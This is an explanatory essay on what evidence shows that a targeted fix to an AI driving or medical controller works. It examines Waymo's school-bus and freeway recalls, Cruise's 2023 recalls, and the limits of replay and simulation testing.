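# When a targeted fix to an AI system should count as evidence that it is safe

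## What a targeted fix is and what it is asked to prove

A targeted fix is a change that a system's maker introduces after an incident to remove one identified failure while leaving the rest of the system as its designers intended. Most engineering repairs fit that description. They become hard to judge when the system is an AI controller, whose learned components use sensor input to choose physical actions such as steering, braking or dosing. Driverless cars are the best-known example, but a flight control function or an insulin-dosing device can also be an AI controller. After a crash or an overdose, the maker usually changes one part and says that it has solved the problem. People disagree about what "solved" has to mean and what evidence would justify the claim.

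### How an AI controller works

An AI controller runs in a loop. Sensors take a measurement, the software computes an action, the action changes the state of the car or the patient, and the sensors measure again. In driving systems, engineers have traditionally split the computing into modules. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division in two open-source systems, Apollo and Autoware: perception processes the sensor data, prediction estimates how obstacles will move, planning decides whether to cruise or stop, and control carries out the planned path.

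Newer systems blur those lines. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the driverless-taxi company's move from many small modules to fewer, larger models, with a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Some companies go further and build "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns raw camera images into steering commands. In Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president says that competitors' growing reliance on such systems introduces risks. The remark needs some discounting because Waymo sells the alternative. But the design does matter for repairs, because an end-to-end network may lack the separate pedestrian detector that an engineer could inspect in a modular system.

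Whatever the layout, the learned components are nonlinear, which causes most of the trouble with fixes. In a linear braking rule, brake force equals some number *k* times the closing speed, so an engineer who raises *k* by 1% knows without a test drive that every braking command will rise by 1%. A neural network instead passes its input through layers of weighted sums and, after each sum, applies a function that bends or cuts off the result. The effect of any one number then depends on many others. A small change in the input, such as a slightly darker jacket, can flip the action from cruising to full braking. Slightly changing the parameters, which are the numbers set by training, can leave the action the same in thousands of situations but alter it in one that looks unrelated.

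### Why nobody can read the behaviour off the parameters

With ordinary software, a reviewer can read the changed lines and work out much of what they will do, but a trained network has nothing comparable to read. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Anyone repairing a controller would want that ability. One obstacle is that single neurons respond to several kinds of feature, so an engineer looking for the neuron that handles pedestrians will probably not find one.

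The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (late 2025) described this research as still limited to toy models or small fragments of larger networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that most of the methods also depend on running the network and recording its internal activity, which is more like watching a program run than reading its code.

A small experiment in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) gives some idea of how hard it is to read weights directly. The experimenters altered one output of a small game-playing controller, gave its weights to an AI model, and asked for a diagnosis and a correction. Of eighteen replies, five diagnosed the fault and four repaired it. Three located the fault but failed to fix it, and two in the same set of trials made the controller worse.

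Formal verification is a partial exception. For a small controller acting in a setting whose physics is known, software can compute a region that contains every state the controlled system could reach. If that region includes no unsafe state, the controller is safe under those assumptions. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) does this for three benchmark control tasks. The paper also notes that for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, no algorithm can compute the exact set of reachable states. A busy street is much more complex than a benchmark task, so makers of the controllers that cause public incidents mostly learn how they behave by testing them.

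### From incident to release

An invented incident will help explain the vocabulary. At dusk, a driverless shuttle travelling at 40 km/h approaches a man pushing a luggage trolley across the road. The perception network scores the likelihood of a person ahead at 0.46, and the planning software brakes only above 0.50. When the score passes 0.50, the trolley is six metres away. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs a little over ten metres to stop, so it hits the trolley.

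A **hazard** is a condition that could lead to harm, in this case a shuttle approaching a person whom its software has not counted as an obstacle. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. **Defect** is a legal term as well as a technical one. The U.S. Code includes defects "in performance" of a vehicle as well as in its construction, components or materials, so a shuttle can have a defect without a broken part. The **root cause** is the underlying error behind the symptom that people saw, which here is late braking. It might be the 0.50 threshold, training data with hardly any trolleys in it, or a planner that allows 40 km/h in light where the cameras do poorly.

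What happens next follows much the same order across industries: a report, a root-cause analysis, a change, validation and release.

The report may come from a crash log, a complaint or an automatic monitor. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company uses a model called the Critic to flag poor driving in its fleet's records.

Root-cause analysis comes second, and it is easy to get wrong. Some tools repeatedly re-run the scenario in simulation while varying the software and the physical conditions. Others, including the one in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), use only the incident recording. The same paper cites a study of 221 bugs in robotics software, which found that failures often span several communicating components even when the eventual fix is in a single file. Kresse and colleagues stress that the dangerous action may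 also come many steps before the failure. In the shuttle's case, no braking command could have prevented the collision once it was six metres from the trolley, so a fix would need to target an earlier point.

Then the maker changes something and validates the change. Validation normally includes regression tests, which check whether behaviour that was right before the change is still right after it. Careful makers also do a change impact analysis, a documented study of what the change can affect and which earlier evidence they must produce again. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes this analysis in its procedure for updating vehicles already in the field, and its case study is an end-to-end driving system from the British company Wayve. After validation, the maker releases the change. Waymo says it generates better alternatives to the flagged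 behaviour, trains on them, tests the result in simulation, uses the Critic to verify the fix, and deploys only after a safety review.

### The forms a fix takes

The shuttle's maker has several options:

- A hand-written rule or guard: if the laser scanner detects anything solid within stopping distance, brake, whatever the network's output.
- A changed threshold: brake at a score of 0.45 instead of 0.50.
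- Retraining on added data: collect 4,000 recordings of people pushing things in poor light and train the perception network again with these included.
- A replaced component: fit a camera that works better at dusk, or swap in a different detection network.
- A narrower operating domain, the operating domain being the roads, weather, speeds or other conditions in which a system is permitted to work: stop running the shuttle after sunset.

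Developers often fix bugs by changing rules and settings. Among 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware, Chen and colleagues counted 147 that added conditional logic, 123 that changed existing conditions, and 177 that updated the system's configuration. These figures need some care because the researchers included only single-file fixes, which selected for small changes. Most of the fixes were also made in ordinary code, which an engineer can read.

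*PRUNE* (2025) sorts methods for repairing the learned parts into retraining, changing parameters directly, and attaching a small "patch" network to the original. Retraining has the widest reach. Kresse and colleagues warn that it modifies the controller's behaviour globally and can introduce new failures, even when the engineer intends a narrow fix.

### Four claims

When a maker says that a fix worked, it could be making any of four claims. The shuttle shows how far apart they are.

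Suppose the maker picks the cheapest option and lowers the threshold to 0.45. The **incident claim** is that the fixed system would not have failed in the incident that prompted the fix. It is true here because a score of 0.46 now triggers the brakes, and the shuttle stops short of the trolley.

The **class claim** is that the fix removes or sharply reduces all failures of the same kind. Somebody first has to decide whether the kind is trolleys at dusk, anyone pushing anything, or any pedestrian in bad light. Suppose it is people pushing objects in poor light, and many of them score between 0.30 and 0.44. The shuttle will still brake late for a woman with a pram who scores in that range, so the class claim is false even though the incident claim is true. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) criticises the standard repair techniques for relying on statistical correlations, which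 often produces fixes that do not generalise.

So the maker retrains the network on the 4,000 recordings, and late braking in such encounters falls from one in 50 to one in 5,000. The class claim is now true. But the new network also gives high scores to steam rising from a drain, so the shuttle brakes hard in front of a bus. The **no-regression claim**, that the fix made nothing else worse, is therefore false.

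Suppose another round of work fixes the steam problem and makes nothing else worse. The **overall claim**, that the fixed system is acceptably safe to operate, can still be false. For example, the shuttle may always have misjudged its stopping distance on ice. The no-regression claim would still be true in that case, because it only compares the new version with the old one, which had the same flaw.

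Each of the four claims needs its own evidence, because a broader claim can be true while a narrower one is false. A fix that cuts a class of failures by 99% could leave the original incident among the remaining 1%. A shuttle could be acceptably safe overall even if the class claim is false, provided people with prams hardly ever cross its route. A maker might also sensibly accept a slightly jerkier ride in return for fewer collisions.

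Researchers who repair neural networks arrived at nearly the same division for their own reasons. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) the first measure is efficacy, the share of the known faulty inputs that the repaired network gets right. The other two compare accuracy before and after the repair:

generalisation = accuracy after − accuracy before, on inputs *similar* to the faulty ones

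drawdown = accuracy before − accuracy after, on inputs *unlike* the faulty ones

Efficacy corresponds to the incident claim, generalisation to the class claim and drawdown to the no-regression claim. The method in that paper provably achieves 100% efficacy, but the experimenters still had to measure generalisation and drawdown. None of the three corresponds to the overall claim, which also depends on how often each situation occurs and how much harm a failure does.

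The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) adds that a manufacturer has to argue that this standard is met both before release and after deployment. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) ties the argument to the vehicle's operating domain and proposes two kinds of criteria. "Global" criteria judge the whole system's performance statistically, while "scenario-based" criteria judge the risk in particular situations. A fix can meet a scenario-based criterion for trolleys at dusk and barely change the system's overall performance.

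### The evidence on offer, and when regulators look at it

Makers and regulators draw on four kinds of evidence. Re-simulation runs the changed software on a simulated reconstruction of the recorded incident, or on variants of it. A coverage argument is a reasoned case that the situations tested represent those the system will meet. It usually forms part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In monitoring under a plan agreed in advance, the regulator first approves what the maker may change and how it must test each change. Data from use then show how the change performs. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the US version of such a plan for medical devices. In re-certification, a regulator or an independent assessor gives the changed system a new approval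 before it returns to use.

US regulators differ on whether they approve a change before or after it is made. For road vehicles, approval mostly comes after, if at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* explains that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before manufacture and relies on investigations and recalls. For many medical devices, a software change that responds to adverse events likely needs a new submission under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). The maker may not sell the changed device until the FDA clears it, unless an authorised plan already covers the change. In aviation, approval also comes first. For any major design change, the federal rules in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* require the applicant to show that both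 the change and the areas it affects comply.

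## Two Waymo fixes and what happened after them

US regulators mostly examine a car's software after it is on the road, so the public record of fixes to driverless cars consists largely of recall reports and what outsiders happened to notice. Two Waymo problems have long public records of this kind. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in 2025 and into closed freeway lanes in 2026. Both times the company named a cause and changed the software, but similar incidents followed.

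A Waymo recall is a report to NHTSA in which the company describes a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns all the cars and updates them itself, so nobody takes a car back to a garage, and the company sometimes files the report weeks after installing the remedy.

### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo eventually reported a defect in which its cars stopped or slowed for the bus and then set off again while the red lights were still flashing.

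In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the behaviour to an old feature and a new software release. The feature moves a car on when the software calculates that it may be blocking a "priority vehicle", a group that includes public buses and school buses. Waymo says this had never led a car past a stopped school bus in this way before the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

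The August release was an ordinary update and was not meant to change how the cars handled school buses. Waymo changed the prediction step, but the failure occurred in the step that decides when to move.

Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's monitoring detected the event, but the company only later recognised it as the first of a series. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the case, reported that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

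That same month, Waymo's engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a company safety committee approved a hotfix, a change released ahead of the normal schedule. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November on all 3,067 affected vehicles, along with other improvements around school buses. The only mention of prior testing in Waymo's chronology is the phrase "following successful validation".

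The Austin Independent School District in Texas kept its own count of illegal passes by Waymo cars, using cameras on its buses. On 5 November, the first day of the rollout, Waymo assured the district in a letter that software updates were in place. By the time the district's lawyers replied two weeks later, it had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's letter (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, the car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school.

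Those five passes are weaker evidence against the hotfix than they look, because the rollout took until 17 November and a car that did not yet have the new software could have committed any pass before that date. They are good evidence against the letter's promise of a working fix on the day Waymo began installing it.

After the district's letter, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those hours, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and told Reuters that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). But it refused to stop driving at those hours. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025),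 Waymo believed the fixes it had already made were sufficient.

Waymo's filing of 10 December lists no collisions and 12 citations that the company had tied to the defect, dated between 25 September and 14 November. The list covers citations wherever they occurred, while Austin's count of 19 covers every pass that its cameras caught. At least seven of the Austin passes are therefore missing from Waymo's list, presumably because they had another cause or nobody had issued a citation.

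In early December the district also helped Waymo collect data. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, described the tests in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. He offered a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours of testing. "After that, they had another two or three violations," he said. By mid-January the district's total was 24.

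That makes five more passes in roughly eight weeks, which is slower than 1.5 a week, but the period included the winter holidays and the numbers are too small to settle much without a statistical test. The district's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by drivers of all kinds. Waymo's cars account for a tiny share of those, but they are also a small share of the traffic. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers make the same mistake.

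NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives an unusually full public account of one of the January passes. The account is preliminary and comes from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January, a Waymo car with no one inside approached a bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road in Austin. The bus had its red lights on and two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a prompt to a remote assistant, a human who can advise the car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, as did five human drivers.

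The hotfix may have worked perfectly that morning. The car moved off because a person gave it a wrong answer, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it moved to avoid blocking anyone. This distinction matters to an engineer looking for a software fault, but the result was the same for the children getting on the bus. The NTSB is still determining the probable cause and is also examining a second pass two days later, which involved a bus on a special-needs route.

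In January, Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country (Education Week, 2026). If so, the failure rate was low. But it may have been low before the fix too, so the fix could still have done little.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to investigate whether the recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the remedy complete. The agency is trying to determine what caused the incidents.

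Despite its query, NHTSA has reached no conclusion about the hotfix and may never reach an adverse one. The statement that "most" incidents came after the hotfix shows that cars with the remedy have kept passing school buses, but not whether the hotfix made this less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the hotfix reached every car, and close to a year has passed since then, so even a fix that cut the weekly rate by three-quarters could leave more incidents after it than before it.

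### Freeway work zones

The freeway case took longer, and Waymo changed its system three times during it. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Knutsson, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says a safety committee then restricted freeway driving until the company had operational measures in place to make its cars more aware of closures and better at responding to them. On 18 May, after that restriction, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. They drove between the cones that closed off the neighbouring lane, rather than missing a sign at the top of a ramp. Waymo says the software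 either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of the zone, but it doesn't say which explanation applied to which car.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes. By then it had recorded at least 13 entries. On 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

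The remedy was much broader than the one for school buses. The new software was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might already be inside one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in construction zones. Outside the car, Waymo changed how it identified planned closures and enabled remote assistants to do more to help a car that had entered one. Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

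If Waymo's later list is complete, the summer was quiet. But between 1 October and 6 November the company recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. On 6 November it updated the software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to a filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). This probably means keeping cars away from closures rather than improving how they drive near them. On 9 November three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

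California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, has said that three Waymos entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to the Associated Press report in Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo's federal filing gives the date as 9 November. Either these were two separate events or one of the dates is wrong. The difference matters for judging the third change, because that update came between the two dates. Waymo has the most reason to prefer the earlier date, so its use of the later one is some evidence that the later date is right.

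Around the same time, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to overtake California Highway Patrol cars that were driving across the lanes ahead of it to slow traffic. The car briefly went onto the shoulder before police blocked its way, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways under both its permit for carrying the public and its permit for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The department called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), a DMV spokesman stressed that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that had followed the events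 of 18 May. Those actions correspond to the second freeway pause and the June remedy, so the state had already seen the same kind of incident recur after one fix.

The restriction stays until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrective action works. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV wants proof that the cars, without a human at the wheel, will reliably notice and react to work zones, emergency vehicles and other dangers on freeways. It will review whatever steps Waymo submits and has set no timetable. As reported, the condition doesn't specify a failure rate, a number of test miles or a list of scenarios, so the DMV will decide what counts as "reliably."

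Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed a second freeway recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles. The interim remedy is to keep them off freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. Rivers reported that the company was still working on a final fix at the end of November.

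### Which claims held up

The incident claim, that the fixed car would have behaved properly in the original incident, has held up better for the school-bus fix than for the freeway fix. The school-bus hotfix reversed the priority that Waymo blamed, and every citation that Waymo linked to the defect dates from before the rollout ended. On 12 January the car stayed stopped until a human told it, in effect, that it could go. Still, outsiders have to take Waymo's diagnosis and validation largely on trust. There is more reason to doubt the claim for the freeway fix. In May the cars drove between cones into a closed lane, and in November cars with newer software entered lanes closed by cones. The November incidents make a successful replay of May's situation less convincing, though they don't prove that the June version would have failed in that exact situation, because the scenes may have differed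 in a way that matters to the software.

Whether the class claim holds depends largely on who defines the class. In its recall, Waymo defined it narrowly, as cases where a car moves off because the software calculates that it is blocking a priority vehicle. The hotfix may well have removed that class. The school district, as most parents would, counted any case of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus. The hotfix did not remove that broader class, and NHTSA is now trying to find out whether it sharply reduced the number of cases.

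The June freeway remedy did worse. It was meant to cover construction zones in general, but 11 more incidents followed within five months of the return to freeways. Before the remedy, Waymo had recorded at least 13 in the six months or so since public freeway rides began. Both periods therefore averaged about two a month. The comparison is crude because the fleet was growing and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. The incidents also come in clusters, five on one day and seven on another, probably because cars with identical software met the same closure. Calculating a fair rate would require the number of closures that the cars passed correctly. The remedy plainly did not end the problem, and a claim that it sharply reduced the problem would need that number as support.

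Neither case offers much public evidence for or against the no-regression claim. The only clear regression came at the start of these events, when the August 2025 release made the cars worse around school buses. Whatever regression tests Waymo ran on that release did not stop it from reaching the streets.

Waymo's best numbers are for its overall safety claim. By its own figures, which Potter reports, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, across the miles they have driven with no human at the wheel. If those figures are right, a city that replaced more human drivers with Waymos would have fewer people in hospital. But the figures can't be used to judge whether either fix worked. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus defect or the autumn freeway incidents, so the crash record would have looked the same if both fixes had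 done nothing.

The figures also combine all the places where Waymo drives, and the company only began offering freeway rides to the public in late 2025. A system can be much safer than human drivers overall and still endanger a road crew working behind cones. California's order reflects that possibility, since it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them keep driving everywhere else.

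## First view: replay the incident and show that the fixed system handles it

After a crash, the most direct evidence a maker can offer is a replay, a re-simulation of the incident in which the changed car brakes in time or stays where it is. On the first view, the maker can release the fix once it passes the replay and the usual regression tests.

Replaying the incident is a good test because it uses a situation that really happened and may have hurt somebody, whereas most of the dangerous situations a test designer could invent will never happen. Engineers can also repeat the replay as often as they like without putting anyone at risk. If the changed shuttle still hits the man with the trolley in a faithful reconstruction, the fix doesn't work, whatever the other tests show.

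Delay is also a problem, because while a maker gathers better evidence, its cars either sit in a depot or keep driving with a fault the maker may already know how to remove. Road testing is too slow to help much. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) puts the distance needed to demonstrate a human-like fatality rate at hundreds of millions of kilometres.

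### What US recall law requires

US recall law allows a manufacturer to act on this view. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer that reports a safety defect must remedy it free of charge, but can choose whether to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price. It files its remedy programme with the Secretary of Transportation, who publishes it. The section on remedies doesn't require the manufacturer to submit test results or wait for approval. The government's main power is to act afterwards. The Secretary may hold a hearing on whether the manufacturer has reasonably met the requirements and, if it has not, must order it to take specified action.

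NHTSA, which runs the recall system, explains in *What does it mean when a manufacturer initiates a safety recall* that the company's public report must describe the defect, the vehicles, the events that led to the recall, the remedy and the schedule. The agency also monitors whether remedies are effective. However, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that weak controls for verifying manufacturers' information had hindered NHTSA's oversight (DOT OIG, 2018). That audit is eight years old, and NHTSA agreed fully with three of its six recommendations and partly with the others.

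The law also requires a company that fails to repair a vehicle adequately within a reasonable time to replace it or refund the buyer. This safeguard does little for driverless taxis, because a company that owns its whole fleet has no buyers to complain or claim a refund.

### Cruise's two fixes of 2023

Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, twice told NHTSA in 2023 that a software update had solved a problem.

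On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) of 3 April, for recall 23E-029, explains that the software had detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop, but then the rear section hid the front one. The software continued to predict that the hidden front section would keep moving and pull the rear with it, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed. Cruise traced the error to a software release of 12 January. It installed new software on all 300 affected vehicles on 25 March and told NHTSA that "the issue would not recur".

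If the fix worked, those two days are good support for the first view. But the cars had already been running the new software for four days when Cruise completed its investigation on 29 March, and one purpose of that investigation was to "evaluate the software updates". The report does not describe any test of the update.

In the second, much more serious case, a human driver hit a pedestrian on 2 October and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but still hit the pedestrian, then stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over out of traffic. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, according to Krisher (2023), in *GM's Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software*.

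Cruise reviewed driving records and ran simulations for about three weeks to find out whether such an incident could happen again, and concluded that it could, though very rarely. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 2 November, covers 950 units under recall 23E-086. Cruise wrote in the report that, with the updated collision-detection software, the car "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident".

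The October statement is a modest incident claim. The updated car would presumably still have hit the pedestrian, since the update changed only what the car does after a collision. The March statement is broader, because "would not recur" covers every case in which the rear of an articulated vehicle hides the front and then slows down close to the car. That makes it a class claim, and although the class is small, replaying one crash could not establish the claim.

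Outsiders had little chance to check the October claim. NHTSA had been investigating whether Cruise's cars took appropriate care around pedestrians. When it closed the case in January 2025, the agency repeated Cruise's sentence about remaining stationary. It also noted that Cruise had since shut down and that no version of its software was on public roads. The agency mentioned no test of the update in its summary.

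Cruise made a different kind of claim about a third problem, unexpected hard braking. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), filed at NHTSA's request, Cruise wrote that earlier updates had "significantly reduced the risk", and it had shown the agency data on how often such braking occurred. Replaying the eight collisions it listed could not have supported that claim, because showing that hard braking became less frequent requires counting events before and after the change.

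### How a re-simulation works

Cruise did not explain how it knew what the updated car would have done in October. To work this out, engineers usually start from the car's log, which holds its camera images, laser scans, position and commands.

The simplest test is open-loop replay. Engineers feed the recording to the new software and compare its outputs with those of the old version. Because the recording is fixed, the new outputs cannot change what happens next. Open-loop replay can therefore establish what the new software would have detected and decided only up to the first moment when it acts differently. For the shuttle, it would show a braking command as soon as the score reached 0.46. After that, the recording would no longer match what the shuttle's sensors would have picked up, because the recorded shuttle didn't brake.

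Cruise's October fix suits this test unusually well because the car had already stopped, the update affected only its next decision, and the sensors on a stationary car keep recording much the same scene. If the new software kept the car stationary when run on the recorded data, that would come close to proving the claim.

Most fixes change how a moving car drives, and small differences then add up. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) calls this a snowball effect. For example, a slight deviation can make a car miss a green light, and that delay changes everything it meets afterwards. According to *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), older open-loop scores barely correlate with how well a system drives in a closed loop.

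In closed-loop simulation, the software's commands move a simulated car, and the simulator computes what the sensors would detect from each new position. This requires a reconstruction of the scene. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds one from a driving log, using a three-dimensional cloud of small, soft-edged blobs called Gaussians. A program can then render camera images and laser returns from places the real car never went.

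The images get worse as the simulated car moves away from its recorded path, so Li and colleagues label each moment of a simulation as trusted or not, depending on how far the car has strayed. They tested four driving systems but calibrated the sideways limit for only two, at 3 metres and 2 metres, and used 3 metres for the other two. In simulations where traffic reacted to the car, 64% of the collisions that the car caused came at trusted moments. Poor rendering may have been to blame for the rest.

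Before testing the fix, engineers should run the old software in the reconstruction and confirm that it crashes as it did on the road. This is the only test whose correct result they already know. If the old version gets through safely, the reconstruction is missing whatever caused the crash, and a pass by the new version is very little evidence that the fix works.

They should also run the new version many times. When Li and colleagues re-ran two driving systems without changing anything, the collision outcome flipped in 5 to 6% of episodes. A fixed car that would still crash in one run out of five has an 80% chance of passing a single run, a 33% chance of passing five in a row, and about a 1% chance of passing twenty.

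The next step is to vary the incident. The shuttle might travel at 35 or 45 km/h instead of 40, or the man might leave the kerb half a second later. These runs show whether the fix has a comfortable margin or barely works. If the score is 0.46 and the threshold is 0.45, the fix would probably fail after a small change, perhaps a darker jacket on the man.

The regression suite, a library of past scenarios, comes last. It can expose new failures, but only in the kinds of situations it contains.

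### How far to trust the simulator

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. It can create false confidence, when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, or false alarms, when a system fails in simulation but works in reality. False confidence is the bigger danger when a maker wants to release a fix.

Nobody seems to have a good general figure for how often it occurs. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of simulators and reality, of which only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. They call for sets of paired simulated and physical tests that count both kinds of disagreement. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) reports a survey of people who work in the field, in which about half of the follow-up responses said simulators might miss real conditions such as lighting changes and sensor noise.

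For ordinary driving, the results can be very good. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, compared real drives with simulated versions of the same drives. They wanted to estimate average real-world performance from a few real drives and many simulated ones. The variance of their estimate, which measures its uncertainty, is

variance = (1/*n*) × [1 − *k*/(*k* + *n*) × *ρ*²] × variance of one real drive

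where *n* is the number of real drives with a simulated twin, *k* is the number of extra simulated drives, and *ρ* is the correlation between the real and simulated results. If *ρ* is zero, the simulator adds nothing. If *ρ* is close to 1, extra simulated drives are nearly as useful as real ones. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, *ρ* was 0.995, and 138 real drives with simulation gave as precise an average as 807 without it. For a four-legged robot, *ρ* was only 0.07 and the simulator hardly helped.

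So engineers need to check a simulator against reality for each use. The driving result concerns averages, and Luo and colleagues stress that validating a system requires separate work on rare and known failures. Their real and simulated drives also used the same driving software, so after a fix, engineers have to assume that a correlation measured with the old version still holds for the new one.

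*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to replaying single incidents. It used an AI model to generate the camera images for 90 events. The recorded human drive got through all 90 without a failure, which suggests that the simulator was not creating problems. The driving system made the same decision to go or stop on generated images as on real ones in 99.0% of frames. That is reassuring unless the remaining 1% is mostly close calls, where a fix matters most.

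Other results show how much depends on the images. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), a driving system completed a route in all three real runs, failed all three in a standard simulator, and completed all three once the simulator used images reconstructed from real ones. Three runs is a tiny sample, but the standard simulator's failures were plainly false alarms. *RECAST* (2026) reports that the same driving system got different results when only the method of drawing another vehicle changed. Li and colleagues found that one system's detection score was about 30% lower on rendered images than on real ones, even along the recorded path. A difference like that could determine whether a fix that works by a margin of 0.01 passes or fails.

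### Waymo's fatal-crash study

Replay can also test a whole driving system on crashes it never had. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) simulated Waymo's software of the time in fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Of the 107 crashes, 72 had the necessary records and met the study's conditions, which included a speed limit of at most 45 mph.

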